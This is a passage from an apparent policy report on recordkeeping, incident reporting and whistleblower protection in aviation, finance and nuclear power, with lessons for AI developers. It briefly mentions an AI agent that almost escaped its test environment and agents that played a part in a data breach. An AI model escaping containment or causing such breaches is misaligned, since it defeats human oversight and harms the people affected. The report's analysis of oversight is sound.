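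Courts can obtain more only if a judge first examines the material in private and decides that a party can't have a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal any part that becomes evidence. The U.S. Code also bars NTSB accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear that speaking candidly will lead to a larger payout.

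FAA rules prohibit the agency from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But when the FAA proposed longer recordings, pilots and their unions objected that airlines might misuse them and that crews would start to censor themselves. In *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the agency replied that the recordings' value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns. It acknowledged, however, that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the recorder back.

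Privacy concerns have had more effect on video. The NTSB has long wanted cameras in the cockpit, but the FAA has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost, according to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*. Aviation's compromise for sound is to record a great deal but tightly restrict who may use the recordings and for what. An AI developer that logged its employees' conversations would need similar limits in law, because its own promises can't bind a court.

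### Flight 1282: the lost voice recording

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening used as an exit on some versions of the aircraft. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes one record-keeping failure in the cockpit and another in the factory.

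The voice recorder ran for as long as the aircraft had power but kept only the last two hours of sound. The plug came off at 17:12, so someone had to cut the recorder's power by about 19:12 to preserve the audio from that moment. The airline's manual told the crew to do this as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they didn't, and maintenance staff reached the recorder too late. The recovered audio began at 18:31, long after the landing. Without the earlier sound, investigators couldn't establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the interphone.

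The flight data recorder avoided this problem because it held about 68 hours of data. A separate recorder that the airline used for routine monitoring covered the last nine flights. Boeing's engineers used its data to estimate the forces that had let the plug creep upward.

The NTSB had asked the FAA in 2018 to require 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft. Its report lists 22 investigations since then, including this one, that were hampered by overwritten audio. In several, the airline or crew reported the event too late for investigators to save the recording.

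Congress ordered the change to 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2024. It applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025, and existing airliners must comply by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The FAA estimates that a longer recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, whereas replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 before installation. AI developers would probably also save money by choosing a long retention period for their logs at the start. The period should depend on how long a problem can go unnoticed, which for a model could be months.

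### Flight 1282: the missing factory record

The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, which flew 154 times before the plug came off. The NTSB found that the bolts had been left out at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023.

Workers there had found five badly fitted rivets next to the plug, and someone had to open it so that a supplier's staff could replace them. Opening a plug means taking out the bolts, so Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for a quality inspection.

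On 17 September, a message in the factory's tracking system read "if removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first". The only door worker with experience of opening these plugs was on leave for the next two days. On the morning of 18 September, another message read "door is being opened by mechanic". Somebody closed the plug the following day, when no one from the door team was on duty, and workers then covered it with insulation. Because nobody had created a removal record, no inspector checked whether the bolts were back.

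The factory had other records. Its badge system showed which of the door workers had entered the fuselage area that morning, the messages gave the approximate time, and a photograph showed the closed plug without its bolts. The NTSB found out what had happened, but nobody who gave a statement or an interview said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, and the NTSB did not find out who it was or why they had not recorded the work.

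The missing record would have triggered an inspection before the accident, while the badge data and messages were useful only to people who already knew that something was wrong. A compulsory approval entry in an AI developer's release software would likewise trigger an inspection.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight more than individual workers. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than requirements. The company substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, and from 2018 to 2023 they were involved in 16 compliance issues, nine of which Boeing itself disclosed to the FAA. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections, yet workers continued to remove parts without the paperwork. Reporting the same problem repeatedly is of little use if the regulator keeps accepting fixes that don't work.

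Boeing has since simplified the process and is developing a design that would stop workers from fitting the cabin's side panel unless extra devices were holding the plug in place. This physical safeguard is more reliable than a written rule because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to create a record.

### How pilots came to report to NASA

Confidential reporting in the US began after a crash that another airline's pilots could have helped to prevent. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early, according to slides by NASA (2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, an incident described in other NASA slides. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for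 warning other airlines.

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975. Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the FAA's programme received no reports in six months. She said the pilots' union told the FAA that reports could not go to it, because pilots would be confessing to the agency that punished them. The union suggested NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and had no power over pilots' licences.

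NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA receives the reports and knows who sent them. It handles each one as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened, either online or on paper.
2. Two experienced analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
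3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, and keeps no copy of it.
5. It adds selected reports to a public database without identifying details, and destroys the originals.

The returned strip lets pilots prove that they reported on time, even though NASA no longer knows who they are. It resembles the log receipt that would let the tester prove the April run existed. But ASRS protects people by destroying the original record, which a tamper-evident log is meant to preserve.

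Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

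A separate rule, reproduced in slides by NASA (2016), forbids the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. Pilots seem to have kept trusting the system. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in the programme's own newsletter, CALLBACK, claims that the programme had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the total at 2,068,784 by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year.

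### What airlines collect themselves

Many US airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report safety concerns to a joint committee of the airline, the union and the FAA. Most large airlines routinely use software to check data from ordinary flights for signs of danger, such as an aircraft approaching the runway too fast.

| Programme | Who sees the report or data first | How it protects pilots | What it misses |
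|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | NASA's analysts | NASA removes names; the FAA waives some penalties | Events that nobody reports |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Committee of airline, union and FAA | The airline and FAA normally don't punish people for reports that the committee accepts | Unreported events, and reports the committee rejects, such as those of deliberate violations |
| Routine flight-data analysis | The airline's analysts, usually without crew names | A gatekeeper, often a union pilot, controls access to names | The pilots' reasons |

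The programmes work best together. Flight data might show that many crews approach one airport too fast, and pilots might explain in their reports that controllers there keep them high until late in the approach.

### Do these programmes prevent accidents?

Protected reports have led to specific safety fixes. NASA can't order changes, but it had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross that marked closed pavement and move it closer to the runway.

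It is much harder to show that ASRS reduced crashes. US airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Around the time of the TWA crash, the FAA also began requiring equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody can tell from the overall trend how much of the improvement came from the reports.

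In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, a statistical study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that airlines became safer after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They found no improvement after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study did not test confidential reporting directly, but its results suggest that collecting reports is not enough and that someone must also recognise which apparently harmless events could have ended badly.

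Voluntary reports also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Suppose two airlines fly equally often. One has 100 dangerous mistakes and its staff report 60 per cent of them, while the other has 200 and its staff report 20 per cent. The second airline makes dangerous mistakes twice as often but produces only 40 reports, compared with 60 from the first.

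The number of reports also depends on traffic. ASRS reports fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, mainly because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The offer of a waiver also encourages people to report broken rules more than hazards that break no rule. Routine flight data avoids some of these problems because it covers nearly every flight of the aircraft an airline monitors, so analysts can calculate how often an event occurs.

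### Aviation's whistleblower law

Employees who accuse their company rely instead on AIR21, a law passed in 2000 that forbids retaliation against aviation workers who report suspected violations of aviation safety rules to their employer or the federal government. It uses the contributing-factor test but gives employees only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, compared with the three years that California allows for a lawsuit. Unlike the proposed AI whistleblower bill, AIR21 doesn't let workers take a delayed case to federal court.

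The department typically upholds a few per cent of these complaints a year, and considerably more end in settlements. Some complaints arrive late or fall outside the law, and companies have a reason to settle the strongest cases, so the low figure doesn't prove that investigators are unfair. Still, it is unlikely to reassure someone deciding whether to risk a career.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. AIR21 had named airlines and their contractors, so its protection of manufacturers' employees was open to dispute. The new law clearly covered manufacturers and their suppliers. It also directed the FAA to require confidential reporting systems at manufacturers and to convene a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. It left AIR21's 90-day deadline for filing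 complaints unchanged.

The panel found that some Boeing staff doubted whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Its review focused on the unit that does certification work on the FAA's behalf, not on the 737 production line. The NTSB planned to survey production workers but dropped the plan after a seven-week strike, because their answers would no longer reflect conditions at the factory in September 2023. The NTSB noted that anyone who knew more about the door plug might have been afraid to speak. No one has shown that fear kept the workers silent, and they may not have known more.

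### John Barnett and other Boeing whistleblowers

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. He said that the factory lost track of defective parts, that workers fitted some of them to aircraft, and that managers punished him for objecting. Boeing denied his allegations. An FAA review in 2017 partly supported him, finding that the factory could not account for at least 53 parts that failed to meet specifications.

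Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017 and left Boeing soon afterwards. AIR21 gives the Department of Labor 60 days to investigate, but the department took nearly four years to reject his claim. He appealed, and no judge had decided the case when he died in March 2024, seven years after he filed the complaint. He was giving evidence for the appeal that week, and police concluded that his death was suicide.

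The FAA confirmed part of the warning within months, while the man who gave it waited years for an answer about his job. The FAA's finding doesn't prove that Boeing retaliated, since a company can have an unrelated reason to dismiss or demote someone who was right about a danger.

Other workers have made similar accusations. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had excluded him from meetings and moved him to another programme after he warned about gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage. Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems, said that Spirit fired him in 2023 after he reported badly drilled holes in the 737 MAX. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the Renton factory, alleged in 2024 that Boeing had lost track of defective parts and hidden some from FAA inspectors. Boeing says that its aircraft are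 safe and that it prohibits retaliation. If Mohawk's claim is true, the factory's records would have misled an auditor who relied on them alone.

### Why the pilots' system didn't help them

Pilots who report to NASA mainly fear a penalty from the FAA, which has promised to waive it. That waiver does not protect quality managers from being demoted or dismissed by their employers, which is what they mainly fear.

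Anonymity is also easier to preserve in aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can remove the name and airport from a report about a confusing chart and still have a useful warning. A report about missing parts at one factory is useless without the factory's name, and once that is included, managers may quickly guess who wrote it. They may identify the tester who reports the April run in the same way.

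The two kinds of report also require different responses from a company. If a pilot admits to misreading a chart, the airline can improve its training at little cost and without accusing a manager of anything. Barnett's warnings implied that Boeing should slow production and that particular managers had broken the rules. Confidential reporting works well for honest mistakes, but it was not designed to settle conflicts between employees and their bosses.

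### Which of aviation's conditions do AI developers meet?

AI developers have no equivalent of the NTSB. The board can take the recorders and require people to give evidence, and it doesn't regulate airlines or depend on their goodwill. METR's investigators entered OpenAI only by invitation and within agreed limits, and another company could refuse to let them in.

AI developers also have no neutral body like NASA to receive reports. California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office can both take action against developers, so an engineer admitting a mistake to either would be in much the same position as a pilot reporting to the FAA in 1975. An enforcement agency is a better recipient for someone like the tester, who wants the authorities to stop a launch. AI developers probably need both an enforcement agency and a confidential service to which staff at any company could report near misses,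 such as an agent that almost escaped from its test environment. Companies also have to report serious incidents to regulators, but those duties don't waive punishment for an engineer who made an honest mistake.

AI developers have a weaker common interest in preventing accidents than airlines do. A plane crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and pilots die alongside their passengers, so airlines and pilots both gain from sharing warnings. A serious AI disaster could similarly lead to strict rules for the whole industry. But developers compete on the abilities that make their models dangerous, and a detailed warning might reveal a trade secret. The victims may also be strangers who never used the product. An AI failure is easier to conceal or miss than a plane crash. For example, OpenAI at first missed its own agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

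## Unalterable records and paid tips in finance

US law goes further in finance than in aviation. Brokers must keep business records for years in a form that prevents or reveals changes, and the government pays insiders whose tips lead to large penalties. Both systems are old enough that there is evidence of how people get around them.

### What brokers must keep

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities, such as shares, for its customers or for itself. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets how long broker-dealers must keep each kind of record. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012), they must keep core records, such as the daily list of trades and customers' account ledgers, for at least six years, and many others, including business messages, for at least three. They must keep the records easily accessible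 for the first two years.

In 1997 the SEC let brokers keep these records electronically, but only in write-once storage. In October 2022 it added an alternative. A broker may now use a system that permits edits, as long as an investigator can recreate the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lists what the system's audit trail must contain:

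- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action
- where applicable, the identity of the person who acted
- anything else that investigators need to authenticate the record and recreate the original

If someone at a firm under this rule wanted to change the April score from 24 to 19, write-once storage would prevent the edit, so a legitimate correction would need a new record. With the audit-trail alternative, the screen could show 19, but the system would have to keep the 24 and record who made the change and when.

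### Why the SEC relaxed the rule

The SEC made this change so that brokers could comply with the systems they already had for business. Brokers update their records all day, which write-once storage doesn't allow, so many ran a second system mainly to satisfy the regulator. The SEC also began requiring brokers to hand over records and audit trails in a format that common software can read.

This suggests that a rule for AI logs should specify what an investigator must be able to do, such as recover the original score, and leave the choice of technology open. A log that engineers use every day is also likely to be more accurate than a separate archive, because they will notice missing entries.

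But the alternative requires more trust in the firm, because someone who controls the whole system could alter both a record and its audit trail, and the rule doesn't require an outside witness to hold a hash of either. The SEC also used to require that an outside company be able to download the records, but now an executive of the firm can promise to provide them instead. Relying on the firm this much is tolerable for brokers because regulators examine them regularly. No regulator routinely examines AI developers' records, so their logs should combine the audit trail with outside witnesses.

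Whichever option a broker chooses, its system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). This check can catch a record that disappears on its way to the archive, but not a message that never entered the firm's systems.

### Business on WhatsApp

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, discovered this problem at JPMorgan during an inquiry into the bank's trading, for which it had demanded certain messages. Messages from a third party then revealed that JPMorgan's traders had been using WhatsApp and personal texts, and that some of the messages the CFTC had demanded were sent that way (CFTC, 2021). When CFTC staff raised this with the bank, JPMorgan said it already knew that the practice was widespread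 and longstanding.

The practice went back to at least July 2015. JPMorgan's policy prohibited it, but some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy did it too. The bank paid the CFTC $75 million and the SEC $125 million in December 2021. In the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the bank acknowledged that its failures had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and sometimes prevented it permanently.

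The SEC then investigated other firms. In its results for fiscal year 2025, the SEC (2026) counts 95 actions over unrecorded messages since fiscal year 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. Beck and Dickinson, in *SEC's off-channel communication enforcement continues*, count more than 100 firms, probably because some actions covered several. The CFTC's penalties bring the total to nearly $3.6 billion, according to Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*.

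The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined the firm Benjamin Edwards $750,000 in a smaller case that also came to light indirectly. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* traces the case to FINRA's review of a 2022 arbitration award in a dispute over the firm's recruitment of a rival's staff. The arbitrators had sanctioned Benjamin Edwards for withholding documents and text messages. The firm had banned business texts but had no procedure for checking whether anyone obeyed.

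The cases don't show that most of these employees were hiding misconduct. Customers like WhatsApp, and it is quicker than a recorded system. The SEC's current leadership calls the campaign a misuse of resources because the cases "identified no direct investor harm". That is a fair criticism of fining firms billions of dollars without showing that the missing messages concealed fraud. But lost messages can't be checked for fraud, and the SEC said in 2021 that JPMorgan's recordkeeping failures had hindered several investigations.

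AI developers would face the same problem if they had to log their decisions. A vice-president could approve a launch on WhatsApp and enter a blander version in the log. Investigators can ask the other people in the conversation for such messages, including outside evaluators, cloud providers and customers. This fails if everyone's copies have been deleted, which apps such as Signal can do automatically. A company that bans unrecorded messages should therefore check whether staff comply, starting with its executives.

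### Complaints to the audit committee, and a crime of destroying records

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of every company listed on a US stock exchange to set up a channel for complaints about the company's accounting and auditing. The committee's members must be independent directors, and employees must be able to use the channel confidentially and anonymously. California's SB 53 doesn't say who should run an AI developer's channel. But the Sarbanes-Oxley channel would be of little use to the tester, since a report about the April run doesn't concern accounting. Employees who report fraud can also sue over retaliation, as the analyst in *Murray v. UBS* did.

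The same act made it a crime to alter, destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. This provision isn't limited to listed companies or financial records, and it can apply before an investigation begins if the person acts in anticipation of one. An executive at a private AI developer who deleted the April test report to keep it from a federal agency could therefore go to prison.

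Prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult when a company says its normal deletion schedule removed the report. A tamper-evident log could help by showing that the report had existed, when someone destroyed it and who gave the order. But the crime doesn't create a duty to keep records, so a company that never logged its tests would have nothing to destroy.

### How the government pays for tips

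The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added cash rewards, requiring the SEC to pay anyone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. The total award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects, shared if several people qualify.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency sets the percentage. The SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent if it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million. For larger awards it considers how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped, and it may pay more to someone who also reported internally. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report. In fiscal year 2025 it cut eight awards because of delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or benefited from it.

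The number of tips overstates how many people use the programme, because two individuals have sent the SEC many thousands of tips. The table combines the SEC's report with Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Fiscal year | Tips | From the two individuals | From everyone else | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
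| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | About $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Over $158 million |

In fiscal year 2026 the SEC paid 65 people, about one for every 400 tips it received that year. This ratio is only a rough guide to a tipster's chances because awards usually relate to tips from years earlier. Even people who apply for an award after a successful case are usually rejected. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and rejected 275, a success rate of about 15 per cent. One person helped investigators understand complicated transactions and identify witnesses, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

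The CFTC runs a similar programme, which has paid more than $580 million since 2014 in connection with $5.1 billion in sanctions, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026). In September 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that follows the SEC's practice of normally paying 30 per cent when the maximum award is $5 million or less. The rule took effect on 16 October, and the CFTC expects it to cover about 82 per cent of successful claims.

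### Why it matters who hears the report first

Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously limited this right to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, said the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not gone to the SEC, so Dodd-Frank didn't protect him. Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports, but he had missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor.

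The decision follows the statute's definition of a whistleblower, but it leaves an employee who first gives the company a chance to fix the problem with weaker protection than one who goes straight to the government. The pending AI whistleblower bill would avoid this awkward result by protecting reports to superiors and reports to regulators on the same terms.

SEC Rule 21F-17 addresses agreements that discourage people from going to the government. It forbids any action "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff", including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main cases show how broadly the SEC has applied it:

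- In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 in the first such case. It had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the promise had actually stopped.
- In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its departure agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award.
- In January 2024 JPMorgan's brokerage paid $18 million over settlements that stopped customers from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.
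- In September 2024 seven listed companies paid over $3 million between them, again for agreements that made employees waive awards.

Monolith's case is the most relevant to AI developers because it shows that the rule applies to privately held companies. The lawyers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on the same rule. But the rule covers only communications about possible securities violations, so it would not help an employee whose contract stopped her from telling a safety regulator about a dangerous model.

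The SEC brought a record 11 actions under the rule in fiscal year 2024, but Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* found none in the results for fiscal year 2025, so an employee who reads a gag clause can't be sure that anyone will punish the company for it.

### Do insiders and rewards expose fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that management did not disclose itself, employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. No group dominated, which is a good reason to give several kinds of outsider access to an AI developer's records.

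They also compared healthcare with other industries. Much healthcare fraud cheats the US government, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose such fraud a share of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of the others. This suggests that the prospect of a reward encourages employees to report fraud, although healthcare may differ in other ways, such as how easily an employee can recognise a false bill. The study covers only frauds that were discovered.

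In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. The figure covers only people who came forward despite the risk, so it doesn't measure the risk for a typical employee. But colleagues who saw what happened to them would have learned to keep quiet.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that first faced paid whistleblowers under Dodd-Frank with companies that already faced them under state law. Some states already paid people who exposed frauds against the state, including frauds that hurt its pension funds, so Dodd-Frank changed less for companies in which those funds had invested. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent more at the newly exposed companies. This is better evidence than a before-and-after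 comparison, but the result depends on the two groups being otherwise similar, and researchers have to infer undetected fraud from indirect signs.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) examined the common objection that cash attracts greedy people and puts off principled ones. Participants in their laboratory experiment could report law-breaking that benefited their firm but harmed the public. Rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. When other people could judge their decision, participants reported less if the public knew little about the harm. That may be discouraging for AI employees, whose warnings most people would struggle to assess. However, the stakes in the experiment were small, and participants did not risk their careers.

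Internal channels also seem to help. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports from a large hotline provider's clients and found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article on the research, they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlement costs over three years. The hotline may not have caused this, since well-run companies probably both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Still, the result suggests that many reports are not a sign of a bad company.

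### Warnings that nobody acted on

Rewards and hotlines produce information, but someone has to act on it. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 that Bernard Madoff's returns were impossible. His 2005 memo was called *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his customers believed they had about $65 billion with him.

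The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud. Some staff discounted Markopolos because he was neither an insider nor an investor. They also relied too much on what Madoff told them and on documents he had forged. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds most US securities. He expected them to discover that the account did not contain the shares he claimed, but they never checked.

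A tamper-evident log would not have helped catch Madoff, because he could have filled it with invented trades. A single comparison with an independent record would have exposed him. An AI regulator that receives a tip about a hidden test should likewise begin with records the developer doesn't control, such as those of an outside evaluator or a cloud provider. It also needs staff who can tell whether a technical warning is plausible.

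In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. Former employees said the bank fired them after they called its ethics hotline. In 2017 the Department of Labor ordered the bank to pay about $5.4 million to a manager and rehire them, after it had dismissed the manager in 2010 following their report of suspected fraud. Wells Fargo disputed the department's findings.

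The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also missed a chance to intervene. In a 2017 review of its own work, the agency found that its examiners knew in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives. When they asked the bank's head of retail banking about the number, the executive attributed it to a culture that encouraged valid complaints and resolved them. The review found no sign that the examiners had investigated further.

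Her explanation was plausible, given what Stubben and Welch later found. But the examiners could have tested it by reading a sample of the complaints and asking what had happened to the employees who made them. An AI developer that publishes the number of concerns its staff raise should also publish what those concerns were about and whether it fixed anything.

### Could rewards work for AI?

The federal AI whistleblower bill does not pay for tips, but some AI employees may already qualify for SEC awards, because a company that lies to investors about its safety tests could be committing securities fraud. The SEC's 2025 results include charges against the founder of Nate, an AI company, for allegedly raising more than $42 million with false claims about its technology. But the lie would have to matter to investors, and a company could avoid committing fraud by telling them the truth about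 a dangerous model.

A reward tied to penalties under current AI laws would be too small. California can collect at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, and Dodd-Frank awards begin only above that amount. Even if the state paid 30 per cent, the whistleblower would get $300,000, a tenth of the unvested equity that the senior researcher in the earlier example would lose. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty of $30 million for a 30-day breach could support an award of $3 million to $9 million, but the bill doesn't provide for one.

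Percentage awards pay for violations instead of prevention, a more basic problem that larger fines would not solve. Suppose the tester reports the April run on 20 May and a regulator persuades the company to postpone the launch. There may then be no violation to fine, so she gets nothing even though her warning worked. If she waits until after the launch, she might earn millions. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, but she could still earn more by waiting than by reporting early. If the dangerous launch is lawful, there will be no fine and she will get no award whenever she reports.

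Equity makes the problem worse, since an employee with shares loses money if her report hurts the company. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options during periods of false reporting, and that those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. AI developers grant equity mostly to attract scarce researchers, but it could have the same effect.

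A regulator could instead pay fixed awards from a fund that doesn't depend on fines. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already pays for information that helps prevent terrorism. For AI, a levy of $5 million a year on each of six large developers would raise $30 million, enough for ten awards of $3 million. The regulator could pay when a tip led it to order a new test, delay a release or require a repair.

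Someone would then have to decide whether a reported danger was serious enough to justify an award, without a court judgment or a fine as a guide. Employees might exaggerate ordinary disagreements or copy more confidential files than they needed. A panel of technical experts could reject weak claims, and the fund could refuse to pay anyone who took model weights. But two people sent the SEC thousands of tips, which suggests that even sorting tips would take considerable staff.

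Fixed awards are worth testing on a small scale once a regulator has the authority and expertise to act on what it receives. Based on the evidence from finance, they would likely produce more tips, but Madoff's victims lost their money even though Markopolos had given the SEC his analysis for free.

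## Event reports and the right to raise concerns in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and they can read the company's records on any working day. By contrast, the agency Harry Markopolos warned about Bernard Madoff saw Madoff's records only when its staff chose to examine them. The NRC can also shut a plant down or fine a company that punishes an employee for raising a safety concern. Few regulators have so much power over both records and the treatment of staff. Yet in 2024 inspectors found that most operators at a Florida plant would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers.

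### What a plant has to record and report

The main federal rules for power reactors are in Title 10, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). Its Appendix B, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, sets 18 criteria for work that affects safety equipment. Criterion 17 requires the company to keep enough records to show that it did this work properly. A test record must identify the person who took the readings and give the result, whether it was acceptable, and what the company did about any deficiency. Appendix B doesn't require hashes or any other tamper evidence.

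Criterion 16, as quoted in the NRC's *Notice of Violation* to one plant, requires companies to ensure that failures, defects and other "conditions adverse to quality" are "promptly identified and corrected". Companies do this through a corrective-action programme, a database in which any worker can report a problem, however small. Other staff then decide whether the equipment still works, how serious the problem is and who will fix it. If the problem is significant, they must also find the cause and prevent it from happening again.

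Companies must report some events directly to the NRC. Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets the deadlines for telephone reports, and section 50.73, *Licensee event report system*, covers written reports.

| Deadline | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| One hour | A declared emergency; a deliberate departure from the licence's operating limits to protect the public |
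| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the licence requires; an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event that the company plans to announce to the press |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days, in writing | Many of the same events, and most operation that the licence prohibits |

The written report must give dates, approximate times, the cause of each failure or human error if known, and how staff discovered it. It must also assess the danger, mention similar events at the plant and name someone the NRC can question. Companies have to report an event if they discover it within three years of when it happened.

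In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC removed events with little or no safety significance from the list of reportable events, because reporting them took effort that was better spent elsewhere.

Section 50.9 requires information to be complete and accurate "in all material respects". This applies both to what a company sends the NRC and to records the rules require it to keep. A false entry in a plant's own log can therefore break the law even if nobody sends it to the regulator.

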